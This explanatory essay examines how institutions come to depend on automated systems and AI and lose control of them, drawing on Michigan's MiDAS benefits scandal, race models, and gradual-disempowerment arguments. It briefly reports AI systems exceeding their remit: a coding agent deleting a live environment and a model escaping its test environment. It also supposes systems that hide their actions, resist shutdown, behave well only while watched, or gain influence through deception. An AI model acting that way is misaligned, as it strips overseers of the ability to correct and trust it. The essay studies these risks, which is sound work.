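# Institutional Dependence and Loss of Control When Advanced AI Enters Economic and Military Systems

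## What control, accountability and dependence mean

Companies, banks, government agencies and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort information, recommend decisions and, increasingly, carry them out. The systems range from simple scoring software to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some are AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a payment account to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

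Researchers disagree about what will happen as advanced AI enters economic and military systems. Some expect institutions, meaning organisations with lasting roles and rules such as a ministry, a bank or an army, to hand over so much to AI that people can no longer correct them. Others think the danger is overstated, or worry more about institutions that adopt AI too slowly. They disagree about control (whether people can still direct these institutions), accountability (whether anyone answers for what the AI systems do) and dependence (whether the institutions could still work without AI). A change in one of these does not always come with a change in the others.

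### A benefits agency in Michigan

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which pays benefits to people who lose their jobs, had problems with control, accountability and dependence when it used software far simpler than today's AI. Around 2010, the agency owed the federal government almost $4 billion, and auditors told it that its staff were too hesitant to accuse claimants of fraud, according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan. The agency ordered the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to cut costs and catch fraud. In 2012, the year before the system started, it laid off about a third of its workforce. Software does not explain all of those cuts. *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees* (Michigan Public, 2012) reports that 177 of the 432 were temporary workers hired for the recession.

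From late 2013 MiDAS issued fraud findings with no caseworker checking them, and the agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Bridge Magazine reported that fraud cases rose from 7,164 in 2013 to 23,385 in 2014. Some errors arose because the software took what a claimant had earned in part of a quarter and spread it over all 13 weeks. An electrician who earned $9,407 before his layoff and nothing after it therefore appeared to be collecting wages and benefits at the same time. Claimants who phoned to ask what they had done wrong learned only how much they owed. The agency later found that it had falsely accused nearly 21,000 people, 93 percent of those whose cases it reviewed.

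The MiDAS case illustrates the definitions, but MiDAS followed rules that programmers had written, so the case is evidence about institutions and not about the abilities of modern AI.

Control is the practical ability of people to direct a system, notice when it goes wrong, and correct or stop it. Michigan officials had the legal power to stop MiDAS at any time, but control in this practical sense lapsed for nearly two years. In 2014, people inside the agency were telling Steve Gray, a University of Michigan law professor, that the computer was making bad decisions and that their warnings were getting nowhere. Staff did not take over the fraud findings again until August 2015, and in January 2017 the governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human verification, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

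Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. In Michigan, accountability returned much later. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations, and that about 3,000 claimants waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an automated system causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Michigan does not look like a true gap, since officials had chosen the design and the penalties, but it was difficult to get anyone to answer for those choices.

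An institution depends on a system when it is unwilling or unable to bear the consequences of no longer using it. By 2020 staff at Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed every fraud accusation, and Gray, who had helped to expose the scandal, was running the agency and answering to legislators in public hearings. Yet during the pandemic MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims and froze payments for weeks or months. Gray said the system needed an overhaul, but acknowledged that the state was not well placed to replace the vendor, whose contract it had kept extending a year at a time. The agency chose a replacement in November 2022, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system* (2022). The Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026) gives the launch date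 for the part that handles benefits as 9 November 2026, which is eleven years after the agency stopped trusting MiDAS to make fraud findings.

An institution can also lose control of an AI system when it is clear who is accountable for the system and the institution does not depend on it. In December 2025, a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was assigned a routine bug fix and chose to delete and rebuild the live environment, which took a service down for 13 hours (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026, *Signals in the Noise*). The agent was clearly Amazon's, and Amazon could presumably have fixed the bug without it.

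### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers classify human control by a person's role in the system's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person intervenes. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene in time. A decision-support system, which sorts information and recommends actions, belongs to the first group because it leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it, may belong to the second or third.

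These labels describe formal authority, but a person's practical ability to exercise it can be much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a caseworker needs 12 minutes to check a recommendation properly, so she can check 40 in an eight-hour day. If the system sends her 960, she has 30 seconds for each, yet every file will still carry a human approval. Her judgement may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Over the years, it may also suffer from deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task.

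Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, and describe how this happens without anyone deciding on it. As agents prove useful, operators read the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. This account is based on expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits Michigan well enough.

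Officials sometimes argue openly for less human oversight of AI. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left too few people to do it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous network monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, preferred to keep people in the loop.

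Whether Rojas's arrangement counts as control depends on what people can still do from a distance. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the moment of decision or earlier, through its design. They set out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, software gathers data and a person decides. In the middle, the system carries out limited tasks while a person supervises. At the highest, it adapts and acts by itself, and people influence it only beforehand, through testing, doctrine and institutional limits. As autonomy grows, people exercise their authority earlier, and deliberation at the point of action disappears. Annett and Giordano argue that the danger comes more from weak engagement than from autonomy itself. Their scheme is conceptual, with no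 supporting data, and it leaves open how effective that earlier authority is when events differ from what the designers foresaw.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It says that most writing on loss of control never defines the term. A person or organisation in control must also be able to change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with disruptions to its plans, which cyberneticians call requisite variety. The goals of its parts must also fit the goals of the whole. In Michigan the loop failed at an early stage, when complaints and internal warnings arrived but changed nothing.

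On this view, control is always relative to someone and to some level of goals. MiDAS recovered $63 million in overpayments in its first quarter, up from $31 million the quarter before, so the state was meeting its budget goals while claimants had lost control of their own wages. This also means that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when fake AI-generated evidence swamps a court. Some theorists of social systems object that nobody ever controls an institution, because outsiders can only disturb it and watch it respond in its own way. Chin and colleagues answer that shaping an institution's conditions and incentives, which those theorists accept is possible, is already much of what control means. That seems right for present purposes, since what matters here is whether a director can steer an agency imperfectly or not at all.

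### What makes a deployment dangerous

A model that is harmless in one setting can be dangerous in another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, lists three conditions for the severe scenarios it covers. The AI must have capabilities that could undermine human control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so.

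They divide the last condition into criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the AI system interacts with, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud platform. Access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, including the internet, computing resources and other software. Permissions are the specific actions it is authorised to take, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with broad control of a cloud platform may share the same underlying model but pose very different risks. MiDAS had few abilities, but its decisions affected people's incomes, and it had permission to issue a finding that triggered collection.

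Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) base the practical advice in *The Loss of Control Playbook* on nearly the same factors. They argue that nobody can yet measure an AI system's propensities well, but an institution can decide today what to connect the system to. They recommend giving it only the permissions its task requires, the same principle as Rojas's "minimal privileges", and checking whether one failure could cascade through connected systems.

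These factors describe what a system could do, but not what happens to the institution around it over time. The Michigan case suggests that this can matter as much.

### Why an institution keeps a system it knows to be faulty

Dependence can be put as an inequality, which serves here as an illustration and not as a law of behaviour. Let p be the probability that a known fault causes serious harm in the coming year, L the loss if it does, and S the cost of switching the system off, including the cost of getting its work done some other way. The institution keeps the system running while

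p × L < S

Suppose a benefits agency uses software with a fault that has a 10 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, an expected harm of $5 million a year. In year one, the caseworkers who used to do the job still work there, and switching off the software would cost $2 million in overtime and late payments. By year five they have left, and switching it off would cost $25 million. The agency would have to hire and train 200 people at $60,000 each ($12 million), work through a backlog ($8 million) and rebuild its manual procedures and records ($5 million).

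| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of serious harm (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if it happens (L) | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expected harm (p × L) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of switching off (S) | $2 million | $25 million |
| Decision | Switch off | Keep running |

The fault and the managers' knowledge of it are the same in both years. In year one they would switch the system off if the probability were above 4 percent, but in year five only if it were above 50 percent.

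Accountability affects L, which is the loss as the institution counts it. If the agency bears only a fifth of the harm and claimants bear the rest, the agency's expected loss is $1 million, and it keeps the faulty system even in year one. A court that can make the agency pay in full changes that decision, though probably less if it takes nine years to do so.

The decision also depends on how far ahead managers look, because the agency pays S once but faces the risk of harm every year. Ignoring interest, $5 million a year adds up to more than $25 million after five years, so managers who looked ten years ahead would also switch the system off in year five, but many will not be in their jobs that long. Real institutions can also lower p and leave the system in place. Michigan did this when it put staff back on fraud findings, and again when it asked the vendor for more than 150 changes during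 the pandemic.

S does not have to keep rising, either. Ford automated its vehicle quality checks and let go of veteran engineers who had done them, then put 350 experienced engineers, some of them former employees, back on quality work in June 2026. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a Ford vice president admitting that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality product from its design requirements. *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces* (Sellers, 2026) also reports the 350 hires. Ford could regain the expertise because people who had it were still available. If a whole profession had stopped training newcomers, an institution that relied on it would have to pay much more, or might find nobody to hire.

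### Three routes to loss of control

People can depend on an AI system without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegation alone does not establish loss of control, because people may keep real decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Here, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system or institution in practice, whatever their formal authority.

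Many authors use "loss of control" more narrowly. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition, and noted that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. They propose three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes harm that is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control leads to permanent outcomes such as human extinction. The Michigan case would probably count as a deviation.

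People could lose control of an AI system because it pursues aims of its own. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A system can be misaligned without malice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal might hide its actions or resist shutdown, because either would help it keep pursuing that goal.

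A small group could also use AI to escape the checks on its power. A minister or a general normally needs the cooperation of many subordinates, some of whom may refuse an order or report it. Software that does the subordinates' work removes the need for their cooperation. The AI may do exactly what its users ask, so aligning it better with their wishes would not protect everyone else. Bengio and colleagues accept that people might direct AI systems to undermine human control, but think it is very uncertain how many would want to and whether they could succeed.

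Institutions may also lose control gradually, without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, in which over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions erodes human control, and they leave it largely outside their analysis. Bollinger and colleagues describe a similar problem, "institutional compromise", in which an AI agent with a legitimate job keeps optimising beyond the limits its operators intended. They consider it the nearer-term priority because AI systems already have the capabilities it requires. The thesis of gradual disempowerment extends this idea to whole societies, where people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step without any AI seizing power.

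In practice the routes are hard to tell apart. Michigan looks like drift, but Gray did not think it was an accident that the share of jobless residents who qualified for benefits had fallen from 40 to 27 percent. He said it "was baked into the system." The routes can also reinforce one another. Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have enough access and permissions that misalignment or a malfunction could cause a loss of control. An institution that has drifted into dependence has already given AI systems much of that access.

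Several kinds of evidence bear on how far any of this is happening. Theory explains why institutions might hand over decisions and what could follow. Experiments and simulations test particular steps in that process under artificial conditions. Records of use, withdrawals and accidents show what happens in real institutions but seldom include a comparison group. Surveys record what people expect, and trials test which safeguards help.

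## Theory: why competition pushes institutions to hand over decisions

An institution may hand decisions to AI even though its leaders would rather wait, because they expect a rival to go first. Suppose two insurers each employ people to read every claim before paying or refusing it, and each would be content to continue as long as the other did. If one lets software settle claims by itself, it can charge less, pay faster and take customers from the other, which then has to do the same or lose business. Once both have switched, neither has more customers than before, and nobody at either company reads the claims.

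Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by dropping the checks, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept them. Staff at AI companies describe a similar problem. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

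### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model what strengthens or weakens this kind of pressure. Their model describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they note that it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. For institutions adopting AI, "safety" in the model can stand for how much human checking they keep. The fit is loose because a race to adopt a technology rarely has a single winner.

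Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if the winning AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

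Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, there is no risk of disaster and each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.0067. A win is worth 1, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.0067. But the cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. On balance, the team gains about 0.0017 by cutting safety.

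The rival can do the same sum. If the teams take turns choosing their best reply to each other, safety falls from 1 to 0.90, then to 0.84, 0.81 and 0.78, and eventually settles at 0.75. At that level a further cut of 0.01 gains 0.005 and costs 0.005, so neither team wants to move. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. When teams know nobody's capability, the general formula is

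s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. In this example the risk of disaster is now 25 percent, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. Both would have preferred complete safety all round, and neither made a mistake on the way down.

In this example, better information increases the risk. If each team learns its own capability, the risk doubles to 50 percent, because weak teams take more chances with safety. A team with capability c now chooses a safety level of c ÷ 2. The strongest possible team, at 1.5, still chooses 0.75, and every weaker team chooses less.

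If all capabilities are public, the risk of disaster is 52 percent. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e = 1, its safety level equals the gap between its capability and the runner-up's, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care, the runner-up could drop precautions and overtake it. A leader ahead by 0.3 therefore runs a 70 percent risk.

The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1.5:

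| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Halving the enmity between competitors greatly reduces the risk, and adding competitors increases it. At the lower enmity, public information is slightly safer than private information, so Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend secrecy in every case. They also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

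Nobody has measured e or µ for a real industry or pair of armies, so the percentages show only the direction of each effect. The model also leaves out anyone who could punish carelessness, and the teams choose only once, so they can't learn from a near miss.

### Speed in war

In war, the advantage of dropping human checks is mostly speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship detects a missile 40 seconds before impact. Its defences need 10 seconds to identify the missile and 20 to intercept it, and an officer needs 15 seconds to approve the shot. That adds up to 45 seconds, so the ship is hit. Removing the approval step cuts the total to 30 seconds, so the captain removes it, and the captain on the other side does the same. Neither fleet now has an advantage in speed, but a false alarm could start an exchange of fire that nobody has time to stop.

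Planners can extend this reasoning from missile defence to choosing targets and directing units, because the side that decides faster can act before the other responds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create new paths to escalation, which traditional deterrence may not address.

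The argument is much weaker where seconds do not matter. An officer's 15-second delay, fatal in missile defence, makes no difference to a plan that takes a week to prepare. Commanders also want weapons that behave predictably. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think that war could push armed forces to deploy less controllable systems, but only if safer systems are much slower or less capable and commanders care more about speed and capability than about reliability. They add that long wars can wear down a weak state's staff until AI fills posts that people used to hold. They call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not try to quantify it.

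### Cost in business

For a company, the main advantage of handing decisions to software is lower cost. If a human check costs an insurer $8 per claim and software costs $1, an insurer with two million claims a year saves $14 million by replacing the check with software. The saving appears in the next quarterly accounts, while the wrongful refusals that a reviewer would have caught appear later or never. Shareholders who see a competitor's costs fall will ask why their own company still pays for reviewers. Investors also have a large financial stake in AI, with roughly 40 percent of the stock market now tied to expectations about it, according to Axios.

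Firms, however, operate under regulators and courts. A regulator can order both insurers to keep human review, and then neither loses customers by keeping it. In the race model, such an order sets a minimum value of s. Courts can also make an insurer pay for wrongful refusals.

States at war have no higher authority that can do this in the same way. They can sign treaties, but each side then needs to check that the other complies. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The inspectors did so by measuring the neutrons from the missiles' warheads. AI has no comparable test. An inspector might see an approval button on a console and still not know whether the software would wait for approval in wartime.

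Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A treaty on military AI would therefore have to bind competing firms as well as the states that buy from them.

Suppressing competition altogether would create its own risks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argues in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, but a single dominant supplier would make it easier for a small group to escape the checks on its power.

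### Selection and proxies

Race models assume that somebody weighs the benefits and drawbacks of each step. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition could produce the same outcome even if nobody does. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because developers build many versions, derive new versions from old ones, and expand the use of whatever performs well.

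Any trait that gets a system used more widely will spread, whether or not anyone wanted it. An agent that stops to ask permission is slower than one that goes ahead, so companies buy fewer copies. A system that is hard to remove stays in place longer. After many rounds of selection, Hendrycks expects the surviving systems to be good at gaining influence, sometimes through deception. He doubts that the forces that make animals cooperate, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, would protect people, who would have little to offer in return.

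People choose which software institutions use, so they could select for obedience, as farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years. This works if buyers can see obedience and are willing to pay for it. If they see only price and output, selection favours whatever produces low prices and high output, including behaviour they would reject if they could see it.

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano builds an argument on this difference between what people want and what they can measure. Machine learning works by trying many things and keeping those that score well. Institutions already steer by proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force, for example, tracks complaints and reported crime because it cannot observe safety directly. While its tools are weak, the easiest way to reduce complaints is usually to prevent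 crime. With much stronger tools, it may be easier to discourage people from complaining and to hide the force's failures.

Competition makes this harder to correct, because an institution that pursues the real goal may score worse than one that pursues the measure. Something like this happened in Michigan, where the money recovered from claimants doubled in one quarter while many of the accusations against them were false.

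Christiano also considers a more abrupt failure. Training might produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because scoring well while people are watching would help such systems gain it. They might behave well for years and then all stop at once during a war or natural disaster, when people would be least able to replace them.

Hendrycks and Christiano both reason about tendencies, but neither measures how strong they are. Institutions do notice bad proxies and change them, with help from journalists, courts and voters. Christiano's outcome would require AI systems to exploit proxies faster than people could fix them, or to weaken the people who fix them.

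### Is the race real?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can be dangerous even where no race exists. Leaders who believe they are in one may cut corners on safety and treat potential partners as enemies. In the race model, such rhetoric raises the enmity between teams, e. With two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 25 percent, even if the technology stays the same.

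This objection applies better to states than to firms. Governments have some choice about whom they regard as an enemy, but an insurer that loses customers to a cheaper rival is under competitive pressure whether or not anyone calls it a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh does not dismiss the race entirely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 paper in which he wrote that AI might at some point let the leader turn its advantage into a lasting one.

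The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the commercial version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They expect AI adoption to be slowest where errors do the most harm, such as in medicine, partly because regulators demand evidence first.

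They also think that firms gain from keeping control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. In the race model's terms, they believe that µ is high. Self-driving cars fit this view. Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding.

Their argument is persuasive where accidents are visible and the company pays for them, as with robotaxi crashes, but less so for errors such as wrongly refused benefit claims, which usually don't make the news. Adoption has also been fast in some places since they wrote. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code, Axios reports. But programmers can often test code before they use it and undo bad changes, so this is weak evidence about hospitals or courts. Narayanan and Kapoor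 explicitly leave out military AI, where regulators and liability are weakest.

Another objection is that, even if the race is real, slowing down is the greater danger, because a country that falls behind an adversary also loses control. Amadori and colleagues call the strong form of this view the "dominance doctrine": AI will eventually speed up AI research so much that a small lead keeps growing, until the leader can easily disarm everyone else. In the race model, someone who believes this has an e of about 1, or higher if they would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

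The worry is reasonable, because a state that loses a war can no longer direct its own institutions, however carefully it supervised its software. But as Amadori and colleagues point out, the doctrine assumes that the winner can control what it has built. If the winner cannot, moving faster only determines whose system gets out of control. Much therefore depends on how likely a hasty winner is to keep control, and the two sides of this dispute disagree widely about that.

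### Anthropic slows down alone

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

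A strict prisoner's dilemma cannot explain Anthropic's reported six-week pause in pretraining, since no player in that game should ever hold back alone. The race model with public information fits better, because there a leader trades its lead for safety. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. On that account, Anthropic gave up a noticeable part of its lead and kept the rest.

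Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment, which suggests that it did give something up.

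The direct effect on the race was probably tiny. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably understates the setback slightly.

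Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland expects this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the rule stayed in force throughout the period of fastest progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) by 37 days. Since both estimates come from one model, their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

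Limits that applied to every company would do much more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also from the AI Futures Project, roughly estimates that a 15 percent cap on the computing power used to make models more capable would gain about a year if it began in January 2027. The group openly favours slowing down, and its forecasts rest on many uncertain assumptions, but the difference between a few days and a year is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were considerably wrong. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), similarly argues that Anthropic could admit outside evaluators by itself, but that common limits on the pace of progress need other companies to join, and that some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

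A country that slows its own AI development may also slow its rivals abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies learn from American models and sometimes steal from the companies that make them, so weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to copy. If so, a country that slows down loses less of its lead than the race model implies, because in that model each team's capability is independent of the others'.

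Amodei hopes that the larger effect will come from imitation, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. After the first essay, in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the call to slow down, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Public agreement commits a company to little, though, and OpenAI's pause in training that summer followed an incident in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

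Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to set this kind of example, and that doing so pushes the others to go faster. Investors, at least, did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that caution sometimes hurts a company less than its managers fear.

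## Theory: what happens when institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions might stop serving people after handing decisions over to AI, which would make the race to hand them over matter more. The paper's reasoning is that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people to function. A government that neglects its schools ends up with fewer engineers and less tax revenue, and an army that loses its soldiers' loyalty cannot fight. If AI does the work instead, neglecting schools or losing soldiers' loyalty no longer has these consequences.

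Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $400,000 more in tax than it would have from an unschooled adult (both figures are invented). Its leaders would fund the school even if they cared nothing for children. Once software does the adult's job, the extra tax falls to zero, and the school depends on whether leaders care about children or voters can force them to fund it.

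### Five premises

The argument rests on five premises, and each could turn out to be false.

**Institutions treat people well partly because they need them.** This would be false if institutions stopped needing a group that had no other source of power, yet went on treating it well for generations. Pensioners in rich democracies don't meet that condition. Governments spend heavily on them, but pensioners vote, and workers who expect to grow old support their pensions. Institutions may also not serve people very well today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that existing models assume a society that already thinks and functions well enough. Even in a liberal democracy, a majority that wanted a particular data centre switched off could not be sure of getting its way, so AI cannot take that power away.

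**The theory assumes that AI will remove the need for people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers.** This premise would be false if wages kept their share of national income for years after AI could do most jobs more cheaply. Forecasts do not settle whether it is true, because *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that current models differ widely on which occupations are vulnerable.

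A formal model in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) has human economic power falling to zero. It sets the human wage at

w = w₀ × e^(−λL)

where w₀ is the wage before automation, L is the share of work that AI does, and λ is the speed at which wages fall. If λ is 3, wages drop to 22 percent of their old level when AI does half the work and to 5 percent when it does everything, by which time nobody has a job to earn them in. The model assumes the decline in wages, though, so it illustrates the premise and gives no independent reason to believe it.

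Many economists expect people to move into whatever work they still do relatively well, but the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho doubts that this will be enough. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that people who compete with AI may invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to learn from, so that human ability falls while AI improves. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. A drift away from human values could also begin before AI can work alone, while people still have their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win business while producing work that reflects human values less well.

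**Formal controls will weaken as well.** Elections, courts and property rights would continue on paper while officials relied on AI to draft, interpret and carry out the law. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario in which representatives merely ratify what algorithms recommend, because visible emergencies leave too little attention for slow losses. If voters in a heavily automated state still removed governments, and policy then changed, that would be good evidence against this prediction.

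If persuasion becomes cheap, votes may also lose some of their meaning, because elites can partly choose what voters want even though every vote still counts. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites who can pay to shift public opinion. They often leave opinion alone when this is expensive, but tend to push it towards an even split as it gets cheaper.

**The economy, the state and culture will push one another further from human interests.** A company with few workers has more money for lobbying, and a state that collects little tax from wages has less reason to resist that lobbying. Until now, a society whose customs left its people unable to work or fight tended to lose out to its neighbours, which limited how harmful those customs could become. Once AI does the work and the fighting, that limit disappears. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this process starts in culture,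 because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is that social media algorithms have already shifted elections, a claim for which it cites only one work, from 2014.

Petr Jedlička, at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises this premise on sociological grounds in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He points out that in these scenarios feedback only makes things worse, and people do not organise, strike or fight back. He adds that people respond to what they believe is coming, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because of a rumour, so a serious conflict over AI could break out well before AI can replace anyone. The premise would fail if damage in one system regularly led another to correct it. The Michigan case gives some support to both sides, because legislators and courts did correct the benefits agency, but they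 took years.

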